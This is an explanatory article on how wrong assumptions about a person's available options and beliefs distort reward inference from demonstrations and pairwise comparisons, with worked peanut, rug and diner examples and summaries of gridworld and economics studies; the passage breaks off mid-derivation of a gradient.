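# Mistaken assumptions about a person's options and beliefs when inferring their reward function

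## What does a reward learner have to assume about a person's options and beliefs?

Reward inference uses a person's actions or answers to estimate what they want. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula, and economists have long used closely related methods to estimate consumers' tastes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both traditions. Behaviour alone is never enough to establish what someone wants, so the learner (the program doing the estimating) also has to assume which options the person was choosing among and what they thought each would lead to.

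*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging, without noticing a cheaper pack that has a dull wrapper and more peanuts inside. An observer who assumes that the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts. But if the observer knows that the shopper saw only the expensive pack, they can conclude little more than that the shopper wanted peanuts. The shopper's expectations matter too. Suppose the shopper did see both packs but thought the cheap one was stale. The same purchase is then evidence that the shopper likes fresh peanuts, but still not evidence about packaging.

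### Terms

A *reward function* assigns numbers to outcomes or behaviour to represent what a person wants. For the shopper, it might add a point for every ten peanuts and subtract one for every fifty cents. Researchers often write it as a weighted sum of measurable features (here, quantity and price), so learning the reward means learning the weights, written θ.

Tasks with many steps need a richer model, usually a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the decision maker in each state, a reward function, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and the *dynamics*, which are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. For a driver on an icy road, the state is the car's position and speed, braking is an action, and the dynamics give the chance that the car stops and the chance that it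 skids. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A *trajectory*, written ξ, is the sequence of states and actions in one run through such a process, such as the whole drive from home to the office. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person produces to carry out or show a task, for example by steering a robot arm with a joystick to carry a cup across a table. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations. A *pairwise comparison* is a person's choice of the better of two displayed options, such as two video clips of the robot arm.

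Developers train language models on both demonstrations and comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. A polite reply written by an expert is a demonstration, and a judgement that this reply is better than a curt one is a comparison.

### The reward-rational choice framework

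People also reveal what they want in many other ways, such as pushing a robot's arm aside, giving the robot an instruction, or switching it off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a single model for most of this behaviour, which treats each act as approximately the best choice available under the reward function the person has in mind. The model requires a *choice set* C, which contains the options the person chose among, and a *grounding function* ψ, which maps each option to the trajectory, or distribution over trajectories, that it stands for. The grounding function is needed because rewards attach to trajectories, while people often choose something else, such as a sentence or a button.

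| What the person does | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a pairwise comparison | The two trajectories on display | Itself |
| Gives a demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | Itself |
| Switches the robot off, or refrains | "Off" and "do nothing" | "Off": the robot's path so far, then standing still. "Do nothing": the path the robot was going to take |
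| Gives an instruction such as "avoid the rug" | All the instructions in the domain | An even spread over the trajectories that fit the instruction |

The framework lets a learner interpret pressing a robot's off switch as a choice rather than just a command. The learner assumes that the person could have left the robot alone, and maps each option to a trajectory. It can then infer from the press that the person preferred the trajectory in which the robot stops.

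The link from reward to choice is *Boltzmann-rational choice*, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C, and r(c) is the reward, under the weights θ, of the trajectory ψ(c). If an option stands for a distribution over trajectories, r(c) is the average reward over that distribution. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1.

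This formula can be justified in more than one way. Jeon and colleagues derive it from satisficing, the idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. If the modeller knows only that the person's reward falls short of the best by some average amount, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds no further assumption, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. Zeng and colleagues set out a derivation from economics, in which the person maximises reward plus a random term for each option. If the random terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the result is the same formula. Both derivations assume that the person's departures from the best choice are unsystematic. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a paper from May 2026, points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would still have to estimate the value of every action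 exactly.

Bayes' rule then turns a choice into a belief about rewards:

P(θ | c, C) ∝ P(c | θ, C) × P(θ)

P(θ) is the probability that the learner gave to θ before the choice, and the left-hand side is its probability afterward. The numerator of the Boltzmann formula measures how good the chosen option would be if θ were the true reward, and the denominator measures how good all the options would be together under the same θ. A reward function therefore gains probability when it makes the chosen option look good *relative to the alternatives*. A high reward for the chosen option is not enough, because a θ that gives every option the same high reward makes them all equally likely to be chosen. If the choice set holds a single option, as it did for the shopper who saw one pack, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the likelihood is 1 for every θ and the learner should leave its probabilities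 unchanged.

In an invented example, a person walking from the kitchen to the garden can cross a pale rug or take the longer way around it. The learner assigns equal probability to two reward functions. Under "clean rug", going around is worth 1 and going across is worth 0; under "save time", these values are reversed. The person goes around. With β = 2, the probability of that choice is about 0.88 under "clean rug" and 0.12 under "save time", so the learner's probability for "clean rug" rises from 0.50 to 0.88.

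*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the 2020 framework to model demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch together. For demonstrations, it applies the formula one step at a time. The person chooses among actions at each state, and the long-run value of each action replaces r(c).

### Where the two mistakes enter

Let C_H be the person's actual choice set and C_R the set the learner assumes. Freedman and colleagues call a mismatch between the two *choice-set misspecification*. The person chooses according to P(c | θ, C_H), but the learner updates with P(c | θ, C_R). The error is in the denominator of the learner's likelihood, which includes terms for options the person never had or lacks terms for options the person rejected. If a chair was blocking the direct route in the rug example, going around was the only option. The correct likelihood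 is then 1 under both reward functions, and the probability of "clean rug" should stay at 0.50, but a learner that does not know about the chair still raises it to 0.88.

The other mistake is about the consequences the person expects. *Believed dynamics* are the dynamics that the person thinks hold, which may differ from the real ones. Suppose both routes are open, but the walker wrongly thinks the door beyond the rug is locked. The walker then expects that crossing the rug means walking to the door and back again, so somebody who only wants to save time will also go around, with probability 0.88. Both reward functions now predict the choice equally well, so the learner should again stay at 0.50. If it instead uses the real consequences of each route, it reports 0.88. Here the learner has the right list of options but enters the wrong reward for one of them, which can distort the numerator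 as well as the denominator.

In tasks with many steps, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it is likely to lead to, so changing the transition probabilities can change the value of every action. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, argued that a good deal of apparently poor human behaviour comes from mistaken beliefs about these dynamics. For instance, people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia, so they skid on ice or hit a tennis ball into the net with actions that would have worked if the world behaved as they imagine. IRL algorithms that assume the person's internal model matches the real dynamics then learn incorrect rewards. Economists call the corresponding assumption, that people's subjective probabilities equal the true ones, *rational expectations*. Rawat and Rust (2026) still list it among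 the assumptions the field relies on to identify rewards, and call it a strong one.

β does not correct for such errors, although it exists to allow for human imperfection. In the rug example, each walk around the rug multiplies the odds in favour of "clean rug" by exp(β). Lowering β makes each step smaller, but every step still goes in the same direction, so more walks make the learner more confident without making it more accurate. If the chair stays where it is and the learner watches five walks at β = 2, the odds reach exp(10), about 22,000 to 1, even though the walks provide no evidence for "clean rug".

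In general, no method can use behaviour alone to recover both a person's reward function and the rule by which the person turns rewards into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann published this result in 2018, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates it. The learner therefore needs further information about the person, either as an assumption or from additional data.

### Available, feasible and considered options

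"The person's options" can mean several things, and the learner's answer depends on which of them goes into C.

Some options are *physically available*, like the cheap peanuts on the shelf. A product can also be visible but unavailable, such as a sold-out item that is still on display. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) includes this difference in its choice model, where an item that nobody can buy may still remind the shopper of one they can.

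Other options are available in principle, but the person can't carry them out. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) describe a user who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee by steering it with a joystick. An expert could make the arm keep the cup upright, but this user can at best keep the cup from tipping over completely. The paper defines the choice set as the trajectories this particular person can show the robot, and notes that most earlier methods instead included every trajectory consistent with the robot's dynamics.

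Finally, a person's options may be limited to those that come to mind. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (2013) defines options as mental representations, so a possibility in the environment becomes an option only once somebody thinks of it. If a waiter asks for a drinks order before the menu arrives, the diner can choose only a drink they remember, as *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* (2018) notes. Search tools also limit the options people consider. In an example from *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026), travellers tend to look for hotels on one or two booking platforms, which may not list every hotel.

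The options that matter in the formula are the ones the person could have taken and had in mind. The cheap peanuts were available, and the shopper was able to buy them but didn't have them in mind. That last condition is the hardest for an outsider to check, because a camera can show what was on the shelf but not what the shopper noticed.

People also leave options out systematically. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2018), in *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*, start from the fact that nobody can evaluate every possible action. Their later review, *How we know what not to think* (2019), concludes that the actions people consider by default are those that are likely to occur and *generally* valuable. People may therefore overlook an unusual action that happens to be excellent in the present situation, and a learner that includes it in C_R will treat the oversight as a rejection.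 What people consider may also depend on their tastes. A traveller who never looks at hostels may dislike them, or may use a platform that does not list them, and the omission carries information about the reward only in the first case.

Researchers do not usually make these distinctions. Zeng and colleagues say that one limitation of learning from demonstrations is that the model assumes complete information about the available choices.

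### Catastrophic and benign errors

Some wrong assumptions do more harm than others. An error is *catastrophic* here if it moves the learner towards the opposite of the true reward. In the rug example, suppose the walker wants to keep the rug clean but has to step across it because a stack of boxes blocks the way around. A learner that believes both routes were open mistakes the forced crossing for a preference and lowers its probability for "clean rug" from 0.50 to 0.12. A household robot that acts on this result will cross the rug whenever that is quicker.

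An error is *benign* if it causes little or no expected loss. Loss is measured as *regret*, the true reward the learner gives up by acting on a wrong inference, and it depends on what the learner is compared with. Freedman and colleagues compare it with a learner that makes the same inference from the correct choice set. That second learner may itself be far from certain about the reward, so regret can be negative when a wrong assumption happens to bring the first learner's inference closer to the true reward. Because expected loss is an average, a benign error can still do damage in particular cases. A distorted belief about the reward causes no loss if it leaves the learner's actions unchanged. For example, a robot that misjudges how someone feels about rugs does no harm in a house that has no rugs.

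## Why does a pairwise question fix the options when a demonstration leaves them open?

Someone who asks "A or B?" knows which options the person is choosing between, because the question names them. A demonstration shows only what the person did, so the learner has to assume what else they could have done.

### One purchase, two choice sets

Suppose β = 1 and the learner starts with even odds between two hypotheses. Under hypothesis P, the shopper wants peanuts, so the plain pack, which holds more of them, is worth 4, the flashy pack is worth 2, and buying nothing is worth 0. Under hypothesis F, the shopper likes flashy packaging, so the flashy pack is worth 2 and the other two options are worth 0. The shopper noticed only the flashy pack, so they were actually choosing between buying it and buying nothing, and they bought it.

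A learner with the true choice set calculates the probability of the purchase as exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88. This probability is the same under both hypotheses because they assign the same rewards to the two options, so the learner's belief in P stays at 50%.

If the learner wrongly adds the plain pack to the options, that pack contributes exp(4) = 54.60 to the denominator under P, raising it to 62.99, and the probability of buying the flashy pack drops to 7.39 / 62.99 = 0.117. Under F, the plain pack contributes only exp(0) = 1, so the probability is 7.39 / 9.39 = 0.787. Bayes' rule then gives P a probability of 0.117 / (0.117 + 0.787), or 13%, and the whole drop comes from the term for a pack the shopper never saw.

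Each further purchase of this kind multiplies the odds on P by 0.117 / 0.787 = 0.149. After three such purchases, the odds are 0.149³ = 0.0033, so belief in P is 0.3%.

Suppose the learner had instead asked "flashy or plain?" and the shopper had answered "plain". Under P, this answer has probability exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(2)) = 0.88. Under F, it has probability exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(2)) = 0.12. The learner's belief in P rises to 88%.

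| What the learner observes | Options it assumes | Probability under P | Probability under F | Belief in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys flashy | Flashy, nothing (true) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 50% |
| Buys flashy | Flashy, plain, nothing | 0.117 | 0.787 | 13% |
| Buys flashy three times | Flashy, plain, nothing | 0.0016 | 0.487 | 0.3% |
| Answers "plain" | Flashy, plain (true) | 0.881 | 0.119 | 88% |

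Questions can also correct the learner's error, though slowly. An answer of "plain" multiplies the odds on P by 7.39, slightly more than the factor by which one misread purchase reduced them. If three purchases have lowered the learner's probability of P to 0.3%, one such answer raises it to 2.4%, and it takes three to bring it back above 50%.

### Why two options are enough

The question left out "buy nothing", and in a real shop it would leave out hundreds of other products too. In the Boltzmann model this makes no difference. Divide the probability of one option by the probability of another from the same choice set, and the shared denominator cancels:

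P(a | θ, C) / P(b | θ, C) = exp(β (r(a) − r(b)))

The right-hand side does not depend on the rest of C. Under hypothesis P, for example, the odds that the shopper picks the plain pack over the flashy one are 7.39 to 1, whether those are the only options (probabilities 0.881 and 0.119) or buying nothing is also possible (0.867 and 0.117). Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It lets a questioner pick any two options and ignore everything else the person might have chosen.

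The purchase lacks this protection because the learner used the probability of picking the flashy pack out of everything on its list, which is not a ratio between two options. If the only certain alternative was buying nothing, a more cautious learner could calculate how likely the shopper was to take the flashy pack *rather than nothing*. That probability is 0.88 under both hypotheses, whatever else was on the shelf, so belief in P stays at 50%. But if the shopper did see the plain pack and turn it down, that choice is real evidence about packaging, which the cautious learner ignores.

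The same property lets a learner combine answers to separate questions. If a person picks A over B with odds of 3 to 1, and B over C with odds of 2 to 1, the model implies that they pick A over C with odds of 6 to 1.

People can violate this assumption. The standard counterexample in economics is a commuter who likes the car and the red bus equally and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. The model predicts that the commuter will now use each vehicle a third of the time, which keeps the odds of car against red bus at 1 to 1. A commuter who does not care about colour would more plausibly keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses, which makes those odds 2 to 1. Demonstrations are more exposed to this problem than pairwise questions. A robot arm can carry a cup across a table along thousands of nearly identical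 paths, and each adds its own term to the denominator, whereas a question about two paths has only two terms.

Unseen alternatives may also influence the answer to a pairwise question. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a decision partly by what could have happened instead. An evaluator may prefer decision B to decision A, even though A earned more, because A could easily have gone badly and B could not.

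Answers to pairwise questions may also be inconsistent with one another. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four possible responses to a prompt as part of a proof. Its hypothetical evaluators prefer response b to response d 98% of the time, and d to c 94.4% of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula these odds multiply, so the evaluators should prefer b to c by about 826 to 1, but they prefer c to b 64% of the time. No reward function can reproduce all three rates through that formula. The closest fit gives a lower average reward to the pair of responses that the evaluators favoured on the paper's own measure. A learner can therefore know both options exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

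### Who sets the options

Jeon and colleagues call a choice set *explicit* when the person sees its members and *implicit* when the learner has to assume what they were. The choice set in a comparison is among the most explicit of any kind of feedback.

| Feedback | Who or what sets the choice set | What the learner must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Whoever writes the question | Almost nothing, if the person looked at both options |
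| Demonstration | The person's skill, knowledge and surroundings | Every trajectory the person could have shown |
| Correction (pushing a moving robot) | The person's reach and strength, and the robot's current path | Every push the person could have given, and how each would have changed the rest of the path |
| Switching a robot off | The robot's designer, who supplies the switch | Little: whether the person was watching and could reach the switch, and what the robot was about to do |
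| The state a person left the world in | What the person could have done in the time they had | Every state they could have produced, and how long they had been acting |
| A hand-written proxy reward | The designer's imagination and patience | Every reward function the designer might have written instead |

The off switch comes closest to a comparison, but someone who has left the room did not choose to let the robot carry on. Jeon and colleagues point out that once a robot accepts several kinds of feedback, a person who presses the switch has also decided not to push the arm or give an instruction, and that decision is informative too. But using that information requires knowing that the person was aware of the other options.

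Inferring preferences from the state of the world is at the other extreme from asking a pairwise question, because the robot has to assume which states people could have left behind. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have presumably been avoiding it, and the robot should too. That inference assumes that people had time to wear the carpet out. If the carpet arrived this morning, they could not have worn it out yet, so its condition is not evidence of what they want.

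A *proxy reward* is a reward function that a designer writes and tests in a few training environments. The learner can treat it as evidence about the true reward instead of taking it literally. In a 2020 case study, Jeon and colleagues had a robot arm trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table, with 1,371 candidate weightings. A proxy that worked in two training environments was consistent with many weightings, which produced very different paths in two test environments. One improved path and one pairwise comparison then ruled out enough of them that every remaining weighting gave the right path in all four environments. The inference treated the proxy as at least as good in the training environments as any other candidate, but a real designer may have tried only five.

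A learner can sometimes make an implicit set of options explicit by ignoring most of them. When a person pushes a robot arm onto a better path, the learner can compare just two known paths, the new one and the one the robot was already following. It then loses whatever it might have learned from the person choosing this push over all the others.

### How much each kind of feedback can tell the learner

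Explicit options limit how much an answer can reveal. A choice between two options provides at most one *bit*, the information in the result of a fair coin toss, and less if the person sometimes picks the worse option. In the peanut example, where a shopper with β = 1 gives the less likely answer 12% of the time, the answer to "flashy or plain?" provides about 0.47 bits on average.

A choice among N options can carry up to log₂ N bits. If a person steers a robot for ten steps and can move it in any of four directions at each step, there are 4¹⁰ possible sequences, just over a million, so the demonstration can carry up to 20 bits. Much of that information may be irrelevant to the reward, and feedback can't remove more uncertainty than the learner has. If the learner is considering only two hypotheses, even the longest demonstration provides at most one bit about which is true.

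If a person never errs, the limit in which β grows without bound, each piece of feedback becomes a set of inequalities that the true reward must satisfy. A comparison gives one inequality, that the chosen trajectory is at least as good as the other, while a demonstration gives one for every alternative in the assumed set. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid with a goal and a rug. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug, but gives no information about the goal. A single demonstration also rules out rewards that make the goal bad, because the alternatives include paths that never get there.

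A person giving a demonstration searches for a good option themselves, so nobody has to list the options for them. But for each alternative, the learner adds the constraint that the demonstrated behavior has at least as much reward, which assumes the person could have taken that alternative. If they could not, the constraint may be false, and a single demonstration can add thousands of such constraints.

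Some feedback falls between a pairwise question and a demonstration. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes an expert who compares two datasets of demonstrations, which other agents may have produced. The options are explicit and each contains a lot of behaviour, but if the expert only names the better dataset, the answer carries at most one bit of information.

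### What studies of several feedback types have found

In 2020 Jeon and colleagues let a simulated learner choose between requesting a demonstration and requesting a comparison. They used eight 25-by-25 grids, four for training and four for testing, and averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations were more useful at first, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning. Using both led to lower regret on the test grids, measured against acting on the true reward, than using demonstrations alone. It also took fewer requests than using comparisons alone.

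*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* has since examined the same trade-off with four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. It measures the share of possible reward weights that remain consistent with the feedback. In a small grid with two features, the researchers drew 1 to 20 random pieces of one kind of feedback and repeated each draw 100 times. Demonstrations left the smallest share however many pieces were drawn, and a single one narrowed the weights to a thin wedge. Comparisons caught up only at around 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and stops levelled off at a much larger share.

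With unlimited feedback, the order changes. The paper proves that a full set of comparisons leaves strictly fewer possible rewards than any of the other three, provided the comparisons are not redundant. Demonstrations show only that the best trajectory beats the rest, while comparisons can also rank inferior trajectories against each other.

Feedback from a single environment may not determine the reward, even if it is unlimited and includes every kind. If every route through a house crosses the same length of rug, nothing a person does there can show how they feel about rugs. The paper therefore proposes a teaching method that first picks environments that expose different aspects of the reward, then picks feedback within them. The researchers tested it on two families of 50 simulated environments, held out a fifth of each, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. Regret on the held-out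 environments, relative to the best policy under the true reward, fell to zero for every kind of feedback in the simpler family and close to zero in the other, which contained lava. Averaged over both families, the method needed 4.9 environments with demonstrations, 6.9 with either comparisons or corrections, and 8.9 with emergency stops.

Random questions did much worse. In the lava environments they were less useful than random emergency stops, because stops tended to happen just before the robot entered the lava, while two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched. So a question that fixes the options may still not be useful. The simulated teacher was an expert who knew the true reward and the dynamics, and the learner always had the correct choice set.

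The ranking is less clear in larger simulations. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback on six locomotion tasks, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. Each dataset held 10,000 pieces of feedback, mostly about segments of up to 50 steps, and they averaged the results over five random seeds. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons in many tasks. Scores attached to groups of similar states and actions generally did best, though demonstrations did best on a swimming task. Combining all six reward models matched the best single type on one locomotion task but did no better than the average type on another.

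The study by Metz and colleagues came closest to testing different alternatives for a demonstration. They treated each demonstration as the winner of a comparison against random behaviour, rather than against every possible trajectory, and report that this worked better than comparing it with other mediocre attempts. So the choice of alternatives affected the result even when the demonstrations came from the same simulated experts. But the experiment did not restrict what those experts could do, so it does not show what happens when the learner is wrong about their options.

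Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, also replaced the full set, which they consider too large to be practical when the reward function is complex. Their method, LEOPARD, assumes that a good demonstration is better than anything the learning agent itself does, now or later in training. On four simulated control tasks, with 16 random seeds each, it outperformed two existing ways of combining demonstrations with comparisons. Demonstrations alone gave the best results on two tasks, demonstrations with comparisons on a third, and a mixture of all feedback types, including deliberately bad demonstrations, on the fourth.

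LEOPARD's assumption is convenient because the learner has access to the agent's own trajectories, but whether it is true depends on the demonstrator. The joystick user who could not keep the coffee cup upright may be teaching an arm that can. Once the arm keeps the cup level, the method would rank the user's tilted cup above the arm's level one. Brown and colleagues met a related problem in a task where the agent walks beside a cliff. They had to drop the assumption that the agent's attempts were better than the bad demonstrations, because its early attempts could be just as bad.

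*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combined demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops in a single Bayesian inference, whereas earlier work had often trained separate models and merged them afterwards. The joint estimate outperformed estimates from any one kind of feedback, and the resulting behaviour was more robust to changes in the environment. The model treats a demonstration as a choice among all the actions available in each state. It also makes a stop more likely the further the robot's actions have fallen short of the best available ones, so even how the learner interprets a stop depends on what it believes was possible.

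The studies so far used simulated feedback, and most of them assume that a demonstration and a comparison take equal effort, which isn't true for people. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared workload ratings from 12 people who answered pairwise questions about a robot arm with ratings from 12 others who had physically guided an arm in an earlier study. Average physical demand was 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the guiding. Overall workload was also lower for the questions, 17.4 against 24.2, but with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

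Their main experiment concerned demonstrations that had misled the learner. People guiding a robot often neglect some aspect of the task, such as how close the arm comes to a bystander, and the learner then draws false conclusions about it. A standard method keeps those conclusions and has to use its first questions to correct them, much like the learner that misread three peanut purchases. Merker and colleagues instead had the learner discard what the demonstrations implied about the neglected features before it asked any questions. In simulation, this raised reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten across 20 set-ups, with a largest gain of 30.8%. Discarding these conclusions also helped significantly in the study with 12 people, as did telling participants which feature to attend to.

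Merker and colleagues varied which features people attended to, not the options they had. None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 gave the learner a wrong choice set and measured the loss. Some of them report an early advantage for demonstrations, but that result holds for a learner that has guessed the options correctly. Freedman and colleagues varied the assumed choice set in 2020, but only for demonstrations, and left other kinds of feedback to future work.

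## Which mistakes about the options do little harm, and which reverse the inferred reward?

A learner can have the wrong list of a person's options and still infer the right reward. Much depends on whether the person could have chosen the best option on the learner's list. In 2020, Freedman and colleagues classified these mistakes by that question and by whether the learner's list C_R omits some of the person's real options C_H, includes options the person didn't have, or does both.

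### Five kinds of mistake

Suppose a diner likes soup best, salad second, and pie and curry less, and always orders their favorite of the dishes available.

| Class | What the diner could order | What the learner assumes | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Soup, salad, pie | Soup, salad | Soup |
| A2 | Soup, salad | Soup, salad, pie | Soup |
| A3 | Soup, salad, pie | Soup, salad, curry | Soup |
| B2 | Salad, pie | Soup, salad, pie | Salad |
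| B3 | Salad, pie | Soup, salad | Salad |

The letter A means the best option across both lists was open to the person, and B means it appears only on the learner's list. The number 1 means the learner's list leaves out some of the person's options, 2 means it includes options the person didn't have, and 3 means it does both. There is no class B1, because in class 1 every option on the learner's list was open to the person.

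In the A classes, soup is the best dish on both lists, so the order makes sense to the learner. In B2 the soup has sold out, but the learner doesn't know this and thinks the diner turned it down. In B3 the learner also doesn't know about the pie, so the diner appears to have ordered the worst dish on the menu.

If the diner orders something that is not on the learner's list, the mistake is easy to detect because the learner has observed a choice it considered impossible. It can then fall back on some safe default behaviour, so Freedman and colleagues left this case out. They also left out lists that lack the person's best option, because a person who always picks the best option would choose it and reveal that it was missing. The learner can fail to notice the omission if the person sometimes picks the second best.

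Economists' models of demand usually include a catch-all "outside option" for people who bought none of the listed products, and counting purchases of unlisted products in that category can reverse an inferred preference. Campbell (2026) simulated this mistake in *The Choice Set Matters*, using a standard dataset of 24 breakfast cereals in 94 markets. In the simulation, richer shoppers minded high prices less, and the true coefficient for this effect was +13.96. Shoppers in high-income markets could also buy premium cereals from a specialty store, but the simulated researcher knew only about the regular store and counted those purchases as "bought nothing". Richer markets therefore seemed to buy less cereal at the same prices. The estimated coefficient was −2.36, which would mean that richer shoppers minded high prices more. When the specialty store's products were included, the same method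 recovered the true value.

Leaving products out does no harm in the special case where all shoppers share the same tastes and follow the Boltzmann formula. Campbell proves that the missing products then only shift a constant for each market, so a researcher who estimates a separate constant for every market still gets the right weights. In the cereal simulation, sensitivity to price varied with income, so no single constant could account for the missing products.

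### The gridworld experiment

Freedman and colleagues measured the damage from each class by simulating a person and a learner in four 20-by-20 grids. A robot started in the top left corner and moved one square at a time, in any of eight directions, until it reached the goal in the bottom right corner or had taken 35 steps. It received a reward of 2 for reaching the goal, and the rest of its reward depends on two weights, one for the lava it touched and one for each step it took. The learner was given the goal's reward but not the two weights, and it started with equal probability on all their candidate values.

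For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets per grid, or 24 in total, from the paths that would be best under at least one candidate reward. The simulated person always demonstrated the best path in C_H. The learner then interpreted this demonstration once with the correct set and once with the wrong one, and planned a route from each result. Regret is the true reward of the first route minus that of the second, so it is negative if the wrong set helped.

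| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 | Not reported |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 | Not reported |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 | 24.73 |

The median was 0 in every class, so in a typical case the wrong set distorted the learner's belief too little to make its route worse.

The average for A2 is only weak evidence that assuming too many options helps, because 0.04 is tiny beside a standard deviation of 0.49, and with 24 cases a difference of this size could easily be chance. The results for A1 and A2 are also exact mirror images, as they would be if both classes contained the same pairs of sets with the roles swapped, so they amount to a single finding.

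The mean regret for B3 is about as large as the reward for reaching the goal. Half of it comes from one case, which has a regret of 24.7 out of a total of about 49.4 across the 24 cases. Without that case the mean would be about 1.07, still more than four times the mean for B2.

Freedman and colleagues also measured confidence by *entropy*, which is high when a belief is spread over many possible rewards and low when it is concentrated on a few. They subtracted the entropy of the belief based on the wrong set from that of the belief based on the correct set, so a positive number means overconfidence. In these grids, a set that was too short made the learner overconfident on average (+0.256 for A1), and one that was too long made it underconfident (−0.256 for A2).

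Those signs are surprising, since a learner with only the chosen path on its list cannot become overconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey also proved in 2020 that if the person never errs and the learner assumes this, adding options can only rule out more rewards. The gridworld learner allowed for errors, so a short list could inflate its confidence by omitting an option that would have balanced the evidence. Freedman and colleagues do not explain why this was the usual result.

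The researchers used a fifth grid to test a more realistic mistake. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean "end". The learner's list had one more path, which avoided the lava altogether but did not end at the goal. The person demonstrated a long path through lava because it was the best they had thought of, and the learner inferred that they had rejected the path without lava. Regret was 0.666, almost three times the average for B2, the class this mistake belongs to. This is a single case, but one extra path was enough to cause the loss.

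### When errors cancel out

The mirrored results for A1 and A2 reflect a theorem that Freedman and colleagues proved. It concerns pairs of choice sets, X and Y, that meet two conditions:

- The person would choose the same option, c, from either set.
- The person is as likely to have X while the learner assumes Y as the other way round.

Expected regret is then zero. Let V(X) be the true reward the learner earns if it sees c and interprets it using X, and define V(Y) in the same way. If the person has X and the learner assumes Y, regret is V(X) − V(Y). If the roles are swapped, the person still chooses c, so regret is V(Y) − V(X). The two cases are equally likely, and their regrets add up to zero. The same argument applies to the change in entropy.

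The theorem's guarantee of *zero expected regret* means only that losses and gains cancel on average, so a household with one robot may still end up with a loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the 2020 work more strongly, as finding no losses at all in some specific cases.

The first condition holds in all three A classes if the person always picks the best option, because that option is in both sets. This fits the average of −0.001 for A3. The condition fails in the B classes. For example, a diner who ordered salad because the soup had sold out would have ordered soup from the learner's menu. The condition can also fail for people who make mistakes, since a longer menu gives them more wrong dishes to order.

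The second condition is much less realistic because it requires learners to omit real options as often as they include options that the person never had. Jonnavittula and Losey point out that standard IRL errs mainly by including too many options.

Economists who assume that people consider everything on the market make the same one-sided mistake. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) examined the deductibles that households chose for their car insurance. For more than three in four households, the model could not explain the choice unless the household had considered only some of the available deductibles. *The effect of choice set misspecification on welfare measures* (Li, Adamowicz and Swait, 2015) simulated people who rule out any option that fails a cutoff, such as a maximum price. Welfare measures put a money value on changes in people's options. Models that ignored the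 cutoffs or described them wrongly underestimated these measures by 30–50%, and this bias does not average out because it always has the same sign.

A person's options may also depend on their tastes, a problem that *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) calls *choice set confounding*. For example, people who love spicy food tend to eat in restaurants that serve it. If the learner assumes the same menu for everyone, only the real menu varies with the diner's tastes, so exchanging the real and assumed menus no longer gives an equally likely pair.

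### When the inference reverses

The Boltzmann formula shows when a wrong list will push the learner away from the truth. Write the reward as r(c) = θ·φ(c), where φ(c) lists the features of option c and θ their weights. The logarithm of the probability that the person chooses c is

log P(c | θ, C_R) = β θ·φ(c) − log Σ exp(β θ·φ(c′))

To make the choice look more likely, the learner should move θ in the direction of the gradient of this expression, which is

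β (φ(c) − average of φ over C_R)

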